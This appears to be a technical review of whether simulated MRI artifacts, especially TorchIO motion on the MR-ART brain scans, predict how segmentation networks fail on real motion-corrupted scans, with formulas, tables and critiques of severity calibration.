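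In *MID*, Marcianò, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a new score of the same name by applying ROOD-MRI's ghosting, Rician noise and random motion to prostate scans at three severity levels. The score compares a set of images and predicted outlines with a clean reference set, and it needs no expert outlines for the new scans. As each artifact got stronger, segmentation got worse and the score rose. However, the score also responds to changes in the images themselves, so it would probably rise even if the segmentations stayed perfect.

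### Severity levels chosen by eye

These rankings depend on how strong each artifact was, and both main studies chose their settings by looking at images. Mielcarz's team aimed for artifacts that ranged from subtle to pronounced but left the anatomy recognisable. Boone's team relied on their experience with scans from many sites, because they found few measurements of how much real scans vary. Shet's team also inspected previews to limit severity.

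The noise settings show how much this matters.

| Test | Noise, standard deviation | Blur width | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shet and colleagues | 0.05 to 0.20 of the brain's | 0.5 to 1.0 voxels | bias field, blur |
| Boone and colleagues | 0.16 to 0.80 of the image's | not comparable | noise, then blur or gamma in most tasks |
| *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* | 0.15 to 1.40 on normalised images | 0.7 to 2.6 pixels | contrast change, noise |
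| Mielcarz and colleagues | 0.07 to 0.15 of the full brightness range | 0.6 to 1.4 voxels | ghosting, noise |

The units differ slightly, but Shet's strongest noise is close to the mildest noise in the next two tests. Boone's U-Net also performed fairly well at 0.16. Its Dice fell by at least half between 0.16 and 0.32, but Shet's test barely reaches that range. Mielcarz's noise is harder to compare because it depends on the scan. If the brain's brightness has a standard deviation of 0.15 on their scale, their mildest noise is 0.47 times that standard deviation, more than twice Shet's strongest.

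Choosing settings by eye may also exaggerate the harm from noise in particular. Boone and colleagues say that a trained reader could still outline white matter lesions at their strongest noise level, but in their example the U-Net stopped marking any lesions at a much lower level. People are good at reading noisy images, so a setting that looks moderate to them can be extreme for a network that never trained on noise.

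Scores calculated from the settings can have the same problem. *An Unsupervised Approach for Artifact Severity Scoring in Multi-Contrast MR Images* rescales each generator's settings to a score from 0 to 1. For ghosting, the score rises with both the intensity and the number of ghosts. At an intensity of 1, it is about 0.43 for a setting of two ghosts and 0.78 for ten. In TorchIO, however, a setting of two produces one ghost at 50% strength, while a setting of ten produces nine ghosts at 10% each. The setting of ten therefore gets the higher score, even though its ghosts have only about a third as much total energy.

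### Matching artifacts by image change

A fairer comparison would adjust each artifact until it changed the image by the same amount. The simplest measure is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, where $x_v$ and $y_v$ are the clean and corrupted brightness of voxel $v$ and $n$ is the number of voxels in the brain:

$$\text{RMS}=\sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{v}(y_v-x_v)^2}$$

None of these studies matched its artifacts this way. Wang's team came closest by plotting how much each artifact changed the brain's brightness, but they did this on one example scan. A full comparison would need these steps:

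1. Run the clean and corrupted scans through the model's own preprocessing, so that the measurement excludes anything the model never receives.
2. For motion, align the corrupted scan with the clean one first, as Reguig's team recommend.
3. Fix the random choices for each patient, as Wang's team did, so that only the strength varies.
4. Adjust the strength until the RMS change reaches a target. For noise in bright tissue, ghosting and spikes, the change is roughly proportional to the strength, so one trial run is enough. Blur and motion need a search.
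5. Repeat this for several targets and plot Dice against RMS change.

Blur can't produce some target RMS changes, because even a very wide blur only flattens the image to its average. The RMS change from blur can therefore hardly exceed the image's own standard deviation, a limit that doesn't apply to noise.

The first step can change which artifact appears stronger. If tissue of brightness 0.5 in Mielcarz's test has one equally bright ghost over it, the mildest ghosting darkens the tissue by 0.10 and the strongest by 0.18, while noise typically changes it by 0.07 and 0.15. Half of the darkening is a uniform dimming of the original image, which normalisation largely removes. After correcting for that, the ghost changes the tissue by about 0.06 and 0.11, less than the noise does. This is a rough estimate for one kind of voxel, but it suggests that TumorSynth's sensitivity to ghosting isn't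 just due to stronger settings.

RMS change also ignores the pattern of the error. The structural similarity index (SSIM) takes some account of it by comparing small patches:

$$\text{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+c_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+c_1}\times\frac{2\sigma_{xy}+c_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+c_2}$$

Here $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ are the patch averages, $\sigma_x$ and $\sigma_y$ are the standard deviations, and $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero and are usually 0.0001 and 0.0009 when brightness ranges from 0 to 1.

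In a nearly flat patch of tissue with mean intensity 0.5 and standard deviation 0.02, adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowers SSIM to about 0.15. A broad ghost that darkens the whole patch by 0.1 causes the same RMS change but lowers SSIM only to 0.98. Matching the two artifacts by SSIM would require a much stronger ghost or much weaker noise, which could change which one appears worse.

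No measure of image change is neutral, so it makes sense to match by both measures and see which conclusions hold under each. Neither measure shows how often an artifact of that strength occurs in patients, which requires a comparison with real scans or radiologists' grades.

### Can noise and blur stand in for k-space artifacts?

Blur is a reasonable substitute for truncation when testing whether a model needs fine detail. TumorSynth tolerated both fairly well. Blur can also imitate the slight softening caused by many small movements, but it doesn't reproduce ringing or displaced copies.

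Whether blur tests can show how a design choice affects sensitivity to motion and ghosting depends on the task. Boone's team trained U-Nets on cubes 96 or 32 voxels wide. The smaller cubes made ventricle segmentation more sensitive to blur, ghosting and motion. With mild motion, one patient's Dice fell from 0.96 to 0.88 with the large cubes and from 0.93 to 0.46 with the small ones. For white matter lesions, the smaller cubes increased the drop caused by blur from 0.26 to 0.37 but barely changed the drops caused by ghosting and motion.

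Adding noise is a good test of how a model handles noisy scans, but a poor substitute for simulating other artifacts. When Boone's team added only noise during training, noise barely affected the hippocampus network afterwards, and its weighted performance drop on noisy scans fell from 0.38 to 0.01. The network also handled blur, ghosting and motion better, but this benefit was not consistent across the other tasks.

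Training on all 11 transforms separates noise more clearly from the k-space artifacts. For white matter lesions, it cut the performance drop caused by noise from 0.45 to 0.06, but the drop caused by ghosting only from 0.28 to 0.19 and the drop caused by motion only from 0.12 to 0.10. The network had seen examples of every artifact, so unfamiliarity can't fully explain the difference. A developer who tested only noise would have concluded that the problem was nearly solved.

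Warning signals that work under noise may also fail under other artifacts. In *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation*, the network's uncertainty separated failed slices from successful ones fairly well under noise, scoring 0.84 where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Under the line blur that represents motion, it scored 0.25, meaning that the failed slices tended to have lower uncertainty than the successful ones. Blur caused too few failures for a reliable estimate, but a threshold chosen on noisy scans needs a separate check on other artifacts.

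Noise and blur are still worth including because they take little compute and can expose serious weaknesses. But they cannot replace ghosting or motion in tests of segmentation, especially lesion segmentation, where a displaced image of part of the skull can be mistaken for disease.

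## Does simulated motion predict failure on real motion-corrupted scans?

Developers simulate motion to learn how a model will perform when a patient moves during a scan. How closely the simulation has to match real motion depends on the decision they face.

Let $L_{\text{sim}}(m,p)$ be the drop in model $m$'s Dice score when software adds motion to patient $p$'s clean scan, and $L_{\text{real}}(m,p)$ the drop when that patient moves in the scanner. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to use needs the average drop, so the mean of $L_{\text{sim}}$ over patients should be close to the mean of $L_{\text{real}}$. Choosing between models only requires that the model with the smallest drop in simulation also has the smallest drop in reality. Finding out which patients are at risk requires that the patients with a large $L_{\text{sim}}$ are the ones with a large $L_{\text{real}}$.

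A simulator can predict the average effect of motion without predicting which patients' scans will make a model fail. Suppose real motion lowers a model's score by 0.02 in three patients and 0.30 in a fourth, while simulated motion lowers it by 0.09 in all four. The average drop is right, but the simulation misses the only serious failure. Conversely, a simulator that doubles every drop gets the averages wrong but still ranks the models and patients correctly.

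### The MR-ART scans

All three comparisons need paired scans, and most of the evidence comes from one set. *Movement-related artefacts (MR-ART) dataset* (Nárai, Hermann and colleagues, 2022) describes brain scans of 148 healthy adults in Budapest, aged 18 to 75, with a median age of 25. Each had one scan lying still and two while nodding 5 or 10 times at equal intervals, whenever the word "MOVE" appeared on a screen. They kept their heads on the table and returned to the starting position after every nod. Eight people lack one of the moving scans, which leaves 436 volumes.

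Two neuroradiologists graded the images as good, medium or bad (unusable) for clinical use. They didn't know which scans involved nodding. Each scan was graded by only one of them, but they had first agreed on their standards using 100 other scans.

All the scans came from one 3 tesla scanner and used one protocol, a T1-weighted 3D scan with 1 mm voxels and twofold GRAPPA acceleration. The public files are reconstructed images with the faces removed, not raw k-space, and they don't include the angle or duration of the nods.

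### Four segmentation tools on real motion

*Effect of head motion-induced artefacts* (Kemenczky, Vakli and colleagues, 2022), from the same laboratory, used scans of 110 people that are also in MR-ART. It compared FreeSurfer, a widely used package that outlines brain structures with a probabilistic atlas, with three neural networks trained to reproduce FreeSurfer's outlines. Every tool segmented each person's still scan and the scans taken while they moved. The researchers then aligned the segmentations and calculated the Dice score between them. Five radiologists graded the images.

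The table gives the median Dice for structures below the cortex, by the grade of the moving scan.

| Tool | Good | Medium | Bad | Drop from good to bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSurferCNN | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| ReSeg | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Kwyk | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| FreeSurfer | 0.92 | 0.90 to 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.04 |

The networks' outlines were more consistent than FreeSurfer's at every grade, and the pattern for the cortex was similar. But most of this advantage already exists in the good scans, and from good to bad scans, FreeSurfer loses about as much consistency as the networks do. Although Kemenczky and colleagues suggest that the networks may be less susceptible to motion artifacts than FreeSurfer, the networks seem to be more repeatable rather than more resistant to motion. In a separate set of 40 ordinary scans from each of three people, the networks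 again gave more consistent results than FreeSurfer, which supports this reading.

The comparison is less clear because only 11 moving scans were good enough for the first column, and because FreeSurfer crashed on five of the bad scans, which don't count against its score.

The first column also shows that two good scans of the same person don't give a Dice score of 1, because the head lies at a slightly different angle, the noise differs, and the alignment isn't perfect. Simulated motion avoids this loss because the clean and corrupted images come from the same scan. A perfect simulator should therefore give a higher Dice score than real motion.

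### TorchIO against real nods

*Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data* (2024), by Olsson, Millward and colleagues, added simulated motion to the still MR-ART scans and compared the results directly with the real nodding scans.

The default version used TorchIO's RandomMotion with 5 or 10 movements. Each movement had a random rotation of up to 15° about each of the three axes and no shift.

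The modified transform follows the instructions given to the volunteers. The head only tilts up and down. Each nod lasts 2.5 seconds and has four steps, with the head at 7.5° or 15°, and the nods are evenly spaced over a scan of 5 minutes 16 seconds. The artifacts run from front to back, along the scanner's phase-encoding direction.

To compare image quality, they used three measures from MRIQC, an automatic quality-control program. The coefficient of joint variation (CJV) is

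$$\text{CJV}=\frac{\sigma_{\text{WM}}+\sigma_{\text{GM}}}{|\mu_{\text{WM}}-\mu_{\text{GM}}|}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the brightness in white matter (WM) and grey matter (GM). It rises when motion makes each tissue uneven or reduces the contrast between them. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) divides a tissue's average brightness by its variation, and the contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) divides the difference between white and grey matter by the combined variation. Both fall as the image gets worse.

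They also segmented the cerebral cortex with six free tools: FreeSurfer, BrainSuite, ANTs, SAMSEG, FastSurfer and SynthSeg+. The table gives the average difference between simulated and real motion. The Dice rows leave out BrainSuite, which failed to process most of the scans with real motion.

| Simulated minus real | Default TorchIO | Prescribed nods |
|---|---|---|
| Dice, 5 nods | −0.13 | +0.05 |
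| Dice, 10 nods | −0.19 | +0.02 |
| CJV | +0.015 | +0.004 |
| CNR | −0.29 | −0.09 |
| SNR | +0.2 | −0.7 |

The default simulated motion was far too harmful, lowering the tools' Dice scores by 0.13 to 0.19 more than real motion did. Simulating the prescribed nods came much closer, giving Dice scores slightly higher than those under real motion. It also matched the real scans better on CJV and CNR, though not on average SNR.

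Real nodding produced distinct ringing near the cortex. The prescribed nods reproduced this fairly well, but the default motion produced more general blurring.

Olsson and colleagues attribute the default version's poor match to its randomness, but the time the head spends out of place may matter more. In the prescribed version, five nods of 2.5 seconds take up 4% of the scan, and ten take up 8%. In RandomMotion, the head stays in each new position until the next movement. Five movements divide k-space into six segments, only one of which comes from the unmoved head, so displaced copies supply about five sixths of the data. That is about 20 times the share with five prescribed nods. The linear interpolation TorchIO uses to make those copies may add some of the blur. The team changed the rotations, timing and artifact direction all at once, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

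The number of movements is a poor severity scale for RandomMotion. Image quality fell steadily as the number of nods rose from 0 to 5 to 10, both in the real scans and in simulations with prescribed nods. With RandomMotion's default motion, going from 5 to 10 movements did not reliably worsen the quality measures.

Olsson and colleagues defend TorchIO's random design for its original purpose, training, where varied artifacts are useful. They see a need for changes like theirs only when someone wants to imitate a particular movement or scan. That is a fair defence, but it doesn't justify using the default settings to estimate performance in a hospital.

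### How good is a gap of 0.02 to 0.05?

A gap of 0.02 to 0.05 looks like close agreement, with the simulated motion slightly too mild. The rescan loss makes this hard to judge, because Olsson's team aligned the real moving scans with the still ones and resampled the segmentations by taking the nearest voxel, while the simulated scans needed no alignment.

The cortex is especially sensitive to small alignment errors because it is only about 2.5 mm thick. If an error shifts a thin sheet by a distance $\delta$ across its thickness $t$, the Dice score is

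$$\text{Dice}=1-\frac{\delta}{t}$$

The cortex is folded, so a shift in any one direction moves some parts across their thickness and others along their surface. Half of the shift is across the thickness when averaged over all orientations. A misalignment of 0.25 mm, a quarter of a voxel, therefore lowers Dice by 0.125/2.5 = 0.05, as much as the larger of the two gaps.

*Performance of a GPU- and time-efficient pseudo-3D network* reports that registration could not align MR-ART's still and moving scans precisely enough for meaningful voxel-by-voxel measures. If rescanning a person who stays still causes a loss of around 0.05, the prescribed nods match real motion almost perfectly, but if the loss is 0.10, they do more harm than real motion. Measuring that loss would require a second still scan of each person, and MR-ART has only one.

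The change between 5 and 10 nods is easier to interpret, because the rescan loss should be about the same in both and cancel out. The gap between simulated and real Dice shrank from 0.05 to 0.02, so simulated Dice fell by about 0.03 more. The simulator therefore seems to exaggerate the effect of the extra nods. Crashes could explain part of this difference, because the tools sometimes crashed on scans with motion and those scans got no score.

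How the settings were chosen also matters, because a simulator with an adjustable angle can be tuned until it matches the real scans. Olsson's team chose 15° and 2.5 seconds by experiment, but apparently not by fitting the MR-ART results, since the same values appear in an earlier conference abstract, *Large-scale simulation of rigid head motion artifacts in whole brain MRI data* (2023). For that study, one 31-year-old man nodded at regular intervals in a different 3 tesla scanner. The team varied the simulated angle from 10° to 20° and the duration from 1.5 to 3.5 seconds until the simulated images looked similar to the real ones. The same settings then worked fairly well on 148 other people, which is evidence in favor of the simulator.

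Still, nobody knows how far the MR-ART volunteers nodded. In *Effectiveness of navigator-based prospective motion correction in MPRAGE data acquired at 3T*, volunteers who moved on purpose rotated their heads by about 1° to 22°. If MR-ART's varied as much, a fixed angle of 15° could give the right average by being too large for some and too small for others. The match also comes from one scanner, one protocol and one kind of movement.

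### Does the most robust model stay the most robust?

SynthSeg+, a version of SynthSeg, lost the least Dice under both real and simulated motion. This agreement is encouraging but limited evidence that simulated motion predicts real failures, because two unrelated rankings of six tools would have the same winner one time in six.

There is less evidence on the other five tools. Olsson and colleagues give one correlation per tool between Dice and the number of nods, without separate figures for real and simulated motion. The correlation is −0.37 for SynthSeg+, −0.51 for both ANTs and FastSurfer, −0.54 for SAMSEG, −0.79 for FreeSurfer and −0.85 for BrainSuite. We can't tell from these figures whether the tools in the middle rank in the same order under real and simulated motion.

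SynthSeg+ may also have scored best because of how it draws the cortex. Olsson and colleagues noticed that its cortex was thicker and smoother, and partly filled the grooves between folds. By the formula above, moving the outline by 0.5 mm lowers Dice by 0.20 if the cortex is 2.5 mm thick, but by only 0.14 if the tool draws it 3.5 mm thick. A smooth outline also has less fine detail for motion to disturb. Each tool was scored against its own output on the still scan, so the scores measure only consistency. However, SynthSeg+ agreed with FreeSurfer on still scans about as well as most of the other tools did, which is some evidence against this explanation.

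Even studies of real motion disagree on how FastSurfer and FreeSurfer rank. Kemenczky's team found FastSurfer's network significantly more consistent than FreeSurfer, while Olsson's team, using scans from the same collection, found no large difference in Dice. The first team averaged scores across many separate regions and the second scored the cortex as a whole, which may explain the disagreement. If the ranking depends on the measure, a simulation is unlikely to settle it.

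In a different task, the ranking of models on simulated scans clearly failed to predict their ranking on real ones. For *Estimation of head motion in structural MRI*, Bricout, Ebrahimi Kahou and Bouix (2026) trained networks only on scans with TorchIO motion to estimate from a finished scan how much the person had moved. They tested four versions on further simulated scans and on the real MR-ART scans, where they compared the estimates with the radiologists' grades.

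| Version of the network | $R^2$ on simulated motion | Rank correlation with grades on real motion |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.917 | −0.10 |
| Larger network | 0.940 | 0.11 |
| Larger, trained with added noise or blur | 0.921 | 0.66 |
| Larger, also trained with contrast changes | 0.898 | 0.71 |

The version that did best on simulated motion was almost useless on real motion, while the one that did worst on simulated motion did best on real motion. The likely reason is where the scans came from, rather than unrealistic simulated movements. The simulated test scans came from the same project as the training scans, so a network could do well by fitting that project's images closely. The real-motion scans, from MR-ART, came from another scanner and protocol. Adding noise, blur and contrast changes during training prepared the network for unfamiliar images, but the simulated test didn't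 measure how well it handled them.

A stress test that adds simulated motion only to clean scans from the model's own training source leaves out the change of scanner that usually comes with a new hospital. Simulating motion on clean scans from several sites would be a better guide to which model to choose.

Wang and colleagues found, using matched pairs, that simulated motion overstates how well correction methods work, but they still consider it useful for comparing methods with each other. That seems reasonable when the methods are similar and the scans come from one source. When the scans come from different sources, the comparison can mislead, as Bricout's four networks show.

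### Do the same scans fail?

Olsson's team also plotted the quality of each simulated scan against that of the real scan of the same person with the same number of nods. With the default motion, the real and simulated scores were almost unrelated ($r^2$ of 0.02–0.06). With prescribed nods, $r^2$ rose to 0.23–0.24 for all three measures, so the simulation accounted for just under a quarter of the variation in the real scans' scores.

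Some of that quarter is easy to predict because the plots combine scans with 5 and 10 nods, and 10 nods generally made both the real and the simulated images worse. Among people who nodded the same number of times, the real and simulated images probably agree less.

The simulator applied the same nodding motion to everyone, whereas the real scans varied widely, and in some people five nods caused worse artifacts than ten. No simulator can predict which scans will fail without information about how each person moved, so the low figure may not reflect a flaw in the simulator. For segmentation, the question is still open because Olsson's team did not report how well the simulated drop in Dice matched the real drop for each person.

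Wang's dataset, PMoC3D, would allow a fairer test. It contains raw data from eight people, each scanned once while still and three times while moving deliberately, along with the instructions they received and when. It also records which k-space lines the scanner collected in each burst, and existing software can estimate the head's position during every burst. A tester could apply this estimated movement to the same person's still scan, using the same line order, and run a segmentation model on both the simulated and the real motion-corrupted scans. The 24 pairs would be enough to detect a strong relationship.

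One difficulty with the test is that the scanner collected only about a fifth of k-space, so the simulation would have to start from a reconstructed image. Another is that the still scans aren't perfectly still. Wang and colleagues found faint ringing in one, and software that corrected a mildly corrupted scan of the same person produced an image that was cleaner in places than the still scan.

To catch individual failures, a hospital can examine the model's output on the motion-corrupted scan itself. *Evaluation of Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Software Ensembles for Hippocampal Segmentation* (2026) combined several programs that outline the hippocampus and measured the uncertainty of the combined result. Uncertainty rose only weakly with the severity of motion artifacts, with rank correlations of 0.30 to 0.36. The paper cites a stronger result from Shaw's team in 2021, whose network estimated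 the uncertainty due to each type of artifact. Its score had a rank correlation of −0.745 with human ratings of segmentation quality on real low-quality scans. The two results aren't directly comparable, because one concerns artifact severity and the other segmentation quality, and a badly corrupted scan can still give a good segmentation.

### Motion that looks like tissue loss

Dice measures how much an outline changes but not whether the structure appears to grow or shrink. Suppose a model marks 1000 voxels on the still scan. If motion makes it drop 50 voxels at the border, Dice is 2 × 950 / (1000 + 950) = 0.974. If it drops 25 and adds 25 others, Dice is 2 × 975 / 2000 = 0.975. The scores are practically the same, but in the first case the structure seems to have lost 5% of its volume, which could look like disease in a patient with suspected dementia.

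Real motion does produce this bias. In *Head motion during MRI acquisition reduces gray matter volume and thickness estimates* (2015), Reuter, Tisdall and colleagues scanned 12 healthy volunteers several times in one session, while they lay still and while they made different movements. Across several popular software packages, the apparent volume of cortical grey matter fell by about 0.7% for every extra millimetre per minute of head motion. The effect remained after they removed scans that failed a rigorous quality check.

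The bias varied by region. According to a summary in *Tourette syndrome research highlights 2015*, the largest losses were in the temporal lobes and the strips of cortex that handle movement and touch, while some frontal regions appeared thicker. Even when the volunteers tried to lie still, their heads moved by about 3 mm per minute on average, so the "clean" scan in a paired comparison probably already contains some of the bias.

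The effect also appears in models that use these measurements. In *Investigating the impact of motion in the scanner on brain age predictions*, Moqadam, Dadar and Zeighami (2024) trained a model to estimate a person's age from the brain and applied it to 121 MR-ART participants. When the model used cortical thickness, the same people appeared 2.3 years older with 5 nods and 3.5 years older with 10. When it used grey-matter density, they appeared 1.0 and 2.4 years older. The researchers had removed participants with any scan that failed their processing checks, so the shift comes from scans that a study might well have kept.

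Simulated motion reproduces at least the direction of the bias that real motion causes in measurements of cortical thickness. Bricout and colleagues used TorchIO to make 50 corrupted versions of each of 20 scans, then measured average cortical thickness with FreeSurfer. It fell by 0.15 mm for each unit of their motion score, which summarises the size of the simulated movements in millimetres. In the real MR-ART scans, it fell by 0.12 mm for each unit of motion that their network estimated. They found a significant link between estimated motion and a thinner cortex in 12 of 15 real datasets.

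The similarity of the two slopes is weaker evidence than it seems. The network learned its scale from simulated scans in which more motion also made the cortex look thinner, so it may partly use thin cortex as a sign of motion. If so, a still person with a naturally thin cortex would get a high motion score. This matters less for MR-ART, where the volunteers moved on instruction, than for datasets where movement was not controlled.

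A stress test can look for this bias with one extra number. If $A$ is the set of voxels marked on the clean scan and $B$ the set marked on the corrupted scan, the signed volume change is

$$\Delta V=\frac{|B|-|A|}{|A|}$$

Random errors mostly cancel when a tester averages $\Delta V$ over patients, while a systematic bias remains.

### Matching severity to radiologists' grades

In November 2026, Sefercioglu and colleagues linked simulated motion to radiologists' grades of real scans instead of choosing severity levels by eye. They needed this link to set the difficulty of their repair agent's test scans and decide when the agent should recommend a new scan.

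They couldn't measure the damage in a real moving scan directly, because subtracting the still scan would also count misalignment and noise. They used image entropy instead, which measures how widely the brightness is spread over the image. In its usual form it is

$$E=-\sum_v\frac{B_v}{B_{\max}}\ln\frac{B_v}{B_{\max}},\qquad B_{\max}=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_v B_v^2}$$

where $B_v$ is the brightness of voxel $v$. A single bright pixel on a black background has an entropy of 0. The one-pixel move between interleaved passes, which split that pixel into four copies of 0.50, raises the entropy to 1.39. Motion artifacts spread signal around in this way, so entropy rises with motion.

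The calibration went as follows:

1. Take 30 MR-ART volunteers with 60 moving scans, of which radiologists had graded 10 good, 17 medium and 33 bad.
2. Measure how much the entropy of each moving scan exceeds that of the same person's still scan.
3. Add simulated motion to the still scans at many strengths. Record the rise in entropy and the damage, which is the RMS change in the brain divided by the brightness of white matter.
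4. Fit a straight line between the two. The correlation was 0.92.
5. Use the line to assign each real scan the damage at which simulated motion raises entropy by the same amount.

The median damage was 0.028 for medium scans and 0.055 for bad ones. At 0.033, a change of 3.3% of white-matter brightness, radiologists were as likely to call a scan unusable as usable. The agent recommends a new scan when damage is 0.033 or higher.

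These numbers are small compared with those in many stress tests. One of Mielcarz's mildest ghosts has 10% of the original brightness. Where it overlaps tissue as bright as the tissue it copies, it changes the brightness there by three times the rescan threshold, although the average change over the brain would be lower.

The calibration gives simulated motion a clinical scale, which the usual settings in degrees and millimetres lack. But the correlation of 0.92 describes only simulated scans. Step 5 assumes that real and simulated motion do the same damage when they raise entropy by the same amount, and this can't be tested with the data. For example, GRAPPA errors or changes in the magnetic field might raise entropy by a different amount for the same damage.

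The threshold of 0.033 also depends on the scans used to set it, more than half of which were unusable because the volunteers moved on purpose. Entropy is an imprecise guide to damage, so in a hospital where few scans are unusable, a scan with an estimated damage of 0.033 might more often be acceptable. The quartile that separates the team's moderate and borderline levels comes from only 17 medium scans. The team also used the same scale for ghosting and spikes without clinical grades for either, so those severity labels are extrapolated from the motion scans.

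Most importantly for stress testing, Sefercioglu's team ran no segmentation model on the real moving scans. Their threshold marks where radiologists begin to reject a scan, and models may fail earlier or later. Kemenczky's networks kept a median Dice above 0.90 for structures below the cortex on scans that radiologists considered unusable, but a small lesion might disappear on a scan that radiologists would accept.

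The missing step is to run a current segmentation model on the 60 graded scans and on simulated scans of the same people with the same estimated damage, then compare the losses within each grade. This would test whether severity levels that match for radiologists also match for models.

### Patients who move unintentionally

RandomMotion's default version did poorly on MR-ART, but it might not do equally badly on hospital scans, because patients may move differently from healthy volunteers who nod on command and return to the starting position. A confused or frightened patient may turn to one side and stay there, slide down the table or move throughout the scan. RandomMotion may model someone who turns and doesn't return better than prescribed nodding does, because its simulated head also stays in each new position.

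Good evidence on unintentional motion is scarce. Wang's dataset includes three scans in which volunteers accidentally moved when they were meant to stay still, too few to test a simulator. Krag's hospital study measured how real motion affected a commercial tool, but did not compare it with simulated motion. Adding simulated motion to the study's motion-free scans, at strengths matched to the real motion, would show whether it reduces accuracy by a similar amount.

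Work on artifact correction offers indirect evidence. In *Removing Motion Artifact in MRI by Using a Perceptual Loss* (2026), a network trained on real patient motion generally corrected hospital scans better than one trained on simulated motion. This suggests the simulation missed some important aspect of real patient motion, although the network trained on hospital scans may also have learned how images from those scanners look.

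Outside the brain, *NIMARC-MRI* (2026) tested a correction network on a fast type of abdominal scan. The network removed simulated motion well, with an SSIM of 0.863, but did not measurably improve 25 scans with real motion. Their average quality rating was 4.06 in one condition and 4.04 in the other. This failure is hard to attribute to the simulation alone, because earlier filtering had removed the worst scans and most of the rest had only mild or moderate artifacts, which left the network little to improve.

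None of these studies compares how much accuracy a segmentation model loses under real and simulated motion in the abdomen or chest. A paired dataset like MR-ART would be harder to build there. The liver changes shape and position with every breath, so the model's outlines from two scans of the same person could have a low Dice score even if both were perfect. Experts would need to outline the liver in each scan separately, and the tester would compare the model's accuracy on the two scans instead of the overlap between its outlines.

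## Do methods trained on simulated motion work on real motion?

Few studies compare simulated and real motion on the same untrained model. Many more train a network on simulated motion and test it on scans of people who moved during the scan. If the training helps, the simulation must resemble real motion in some useful way.

This evidence is indirect, because simulated motion can be useful for training and still poorly predict how much real motion lowers a model's accuracy. Suppose that, for a model not trained on simulated motion, simulated motion lowers the Dice score by 0.20 and real motion by 0.05. A gap of that size is realistic, since TorchIO's default motion lowered Dice by 0.13 to 0.19 more than real nodding did in *Simulating rigid head motion artifacts on brain magnitude MRI data*. Training on the simulated scans might still teach the model to ignore ripples near the skull and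 reduce the drop from real motion to 0.02. The training would have worked even though the predicted drop was four times the real one. Conversely, a network trained on accurately simulated motion can still fail on real scans because they come from an unfamiliar scanner.

### Segmentation

Shaw and colleagues ran the main experiment on segmentation. They took 272 brain scans from ADNI, an Alzheimer's research archive, and made 15 corrupted versions of each. They then trained networks to outline the cortical grey matter, the hippocampus and the whole space inside the skull. For each structure, they trained one network on clean scans only, one on clean scans with ordinary augmentation (random rotations, shifts and changes of scale), and three with ordinary augmentation plus simulated motion in 25%, 40% and 50% of the training images respectively.

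The test on real artifacts used 106 pairs of ADNI scans. In each pair, an expert had noted artifacts such as blurring, ringing or ghosting in only one scan. After the pairs were aligned, every network was run on both scans. The scores compare the two outputs, so they measure consistency, not accuracy.

The network trained with 50% corrupted images had the highest Dice score for all three structures, a statistically significant improvement. It also had better precision and recall. The 40% network performed similarly, except that it did poorly on the space inside the skull. The network trained only on clean scans came last every time, behind even an older method that doesn't use deep learning.

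The average distance between the outlines did not improve, possibly because this measure is sensitive to stray voxels. Ten stray voxels 40 mm from a hippocampus of 3000 voxels lower Dice by only 0.002, but can add several tenths of a millimetre to the average distance.

Ordinary augmentation produced the largest gain, and simulated motion added a smaller one. Shaw and colleagues explain that spatial differences were the main source of variation in their data. Comparing motion augmentation only with training on clean data would therefore overstate the benefit of simulating motion.

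The test on simulated motion would also have led to a different choice of network for the hippocampus. In that test, the network trained with ordinary augmentation alone beat all those trained with simulated motion, but on real motion the 50% network had the best Dice score.

Training on simulated motion also made the networks' uncertainty more useful. Shaw's team ran each network 100 times with randomly disabled units and measured how much the output varied. On a badly corrupted scan, the networks trained without motion more often produced a different output than on the clean scan, but that output varied too little across runs to warn the user. The output of the motion-trained network varied more where the artifacts were, especially near the surface of the cortex. The team shows this only on example scans, so it is unclear how often it holds.

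Augmentation can improve robustness without simulating MRI. In *Data-Agnostic Augmentations for Unknown Variations* (2025), Vaish, Meister and colleagues added two general-purpose methods to nnU-Net's standard augmentation. MixUp averages two patients' scans, along with their outlines, in random proportions. Auxiliary Fourier Augmentation (AFA) adds a random value at one random frequency of a scan's Fourier transform. The researchers then corrupted the test scans in 14 ways, including motion, ghosting and undersampling, at five severity levels.

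AFA is closer to MRI physics than its description implies. It works much like a spike generator, so the networks had in effect trained on one of the 14 corruptions. But on the heart scans, MixUp and AFA improved robustness to all 14.

Vaish's team also tested the networks on clean scans from other sources, mostly other hospitals. In another experiment, they tried CutMix, which replaces blocks of one scan with blocks from another. The table gives the average Dice score for three of the combinations they tested.

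| Added to standard augmentation | Heart, simulated | Prostate, simulated | Hippocampus, simulated | Heart, other source | Prostate, other source | Hippocampus, other source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.801 | 0.730 | 0.779 | 0.870 | 0.705 | 0.780 |
| MixUp and AFA | 0.862 | 0.770 | 0.830 | 0.880 | 0.732 | 0.790 |
| CutMix | 0.799 | 0.718 | 0.780 | 0.883 | 0.772 | 0.794 |

CutMix did best on scans from other sources in all three tasks but gave no protection against the simulated corruptions. Its advantage on scans from other sources is large for the prostate but tiny for the heart and hippocampus, and Vaish and colleagues call these results preliminary. A developer who chose a method by the simulated test would have rejected CutMix, even though it worked best on unfamiliar prostate scans.

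None of these real tests involved motion, and none of the networks were trained on simulated motion. The study shows that an augmentation can be useful without modeling physics, but it doesn't show whether a motion simulator would have done better.

### Motion correction

Correcting motion artifacts is harder than segmenting images that contain them, because the network has to remove the artifacts. In their 2025 review, Safari and colleagues identify limited generalisability as one of the field's main problems.

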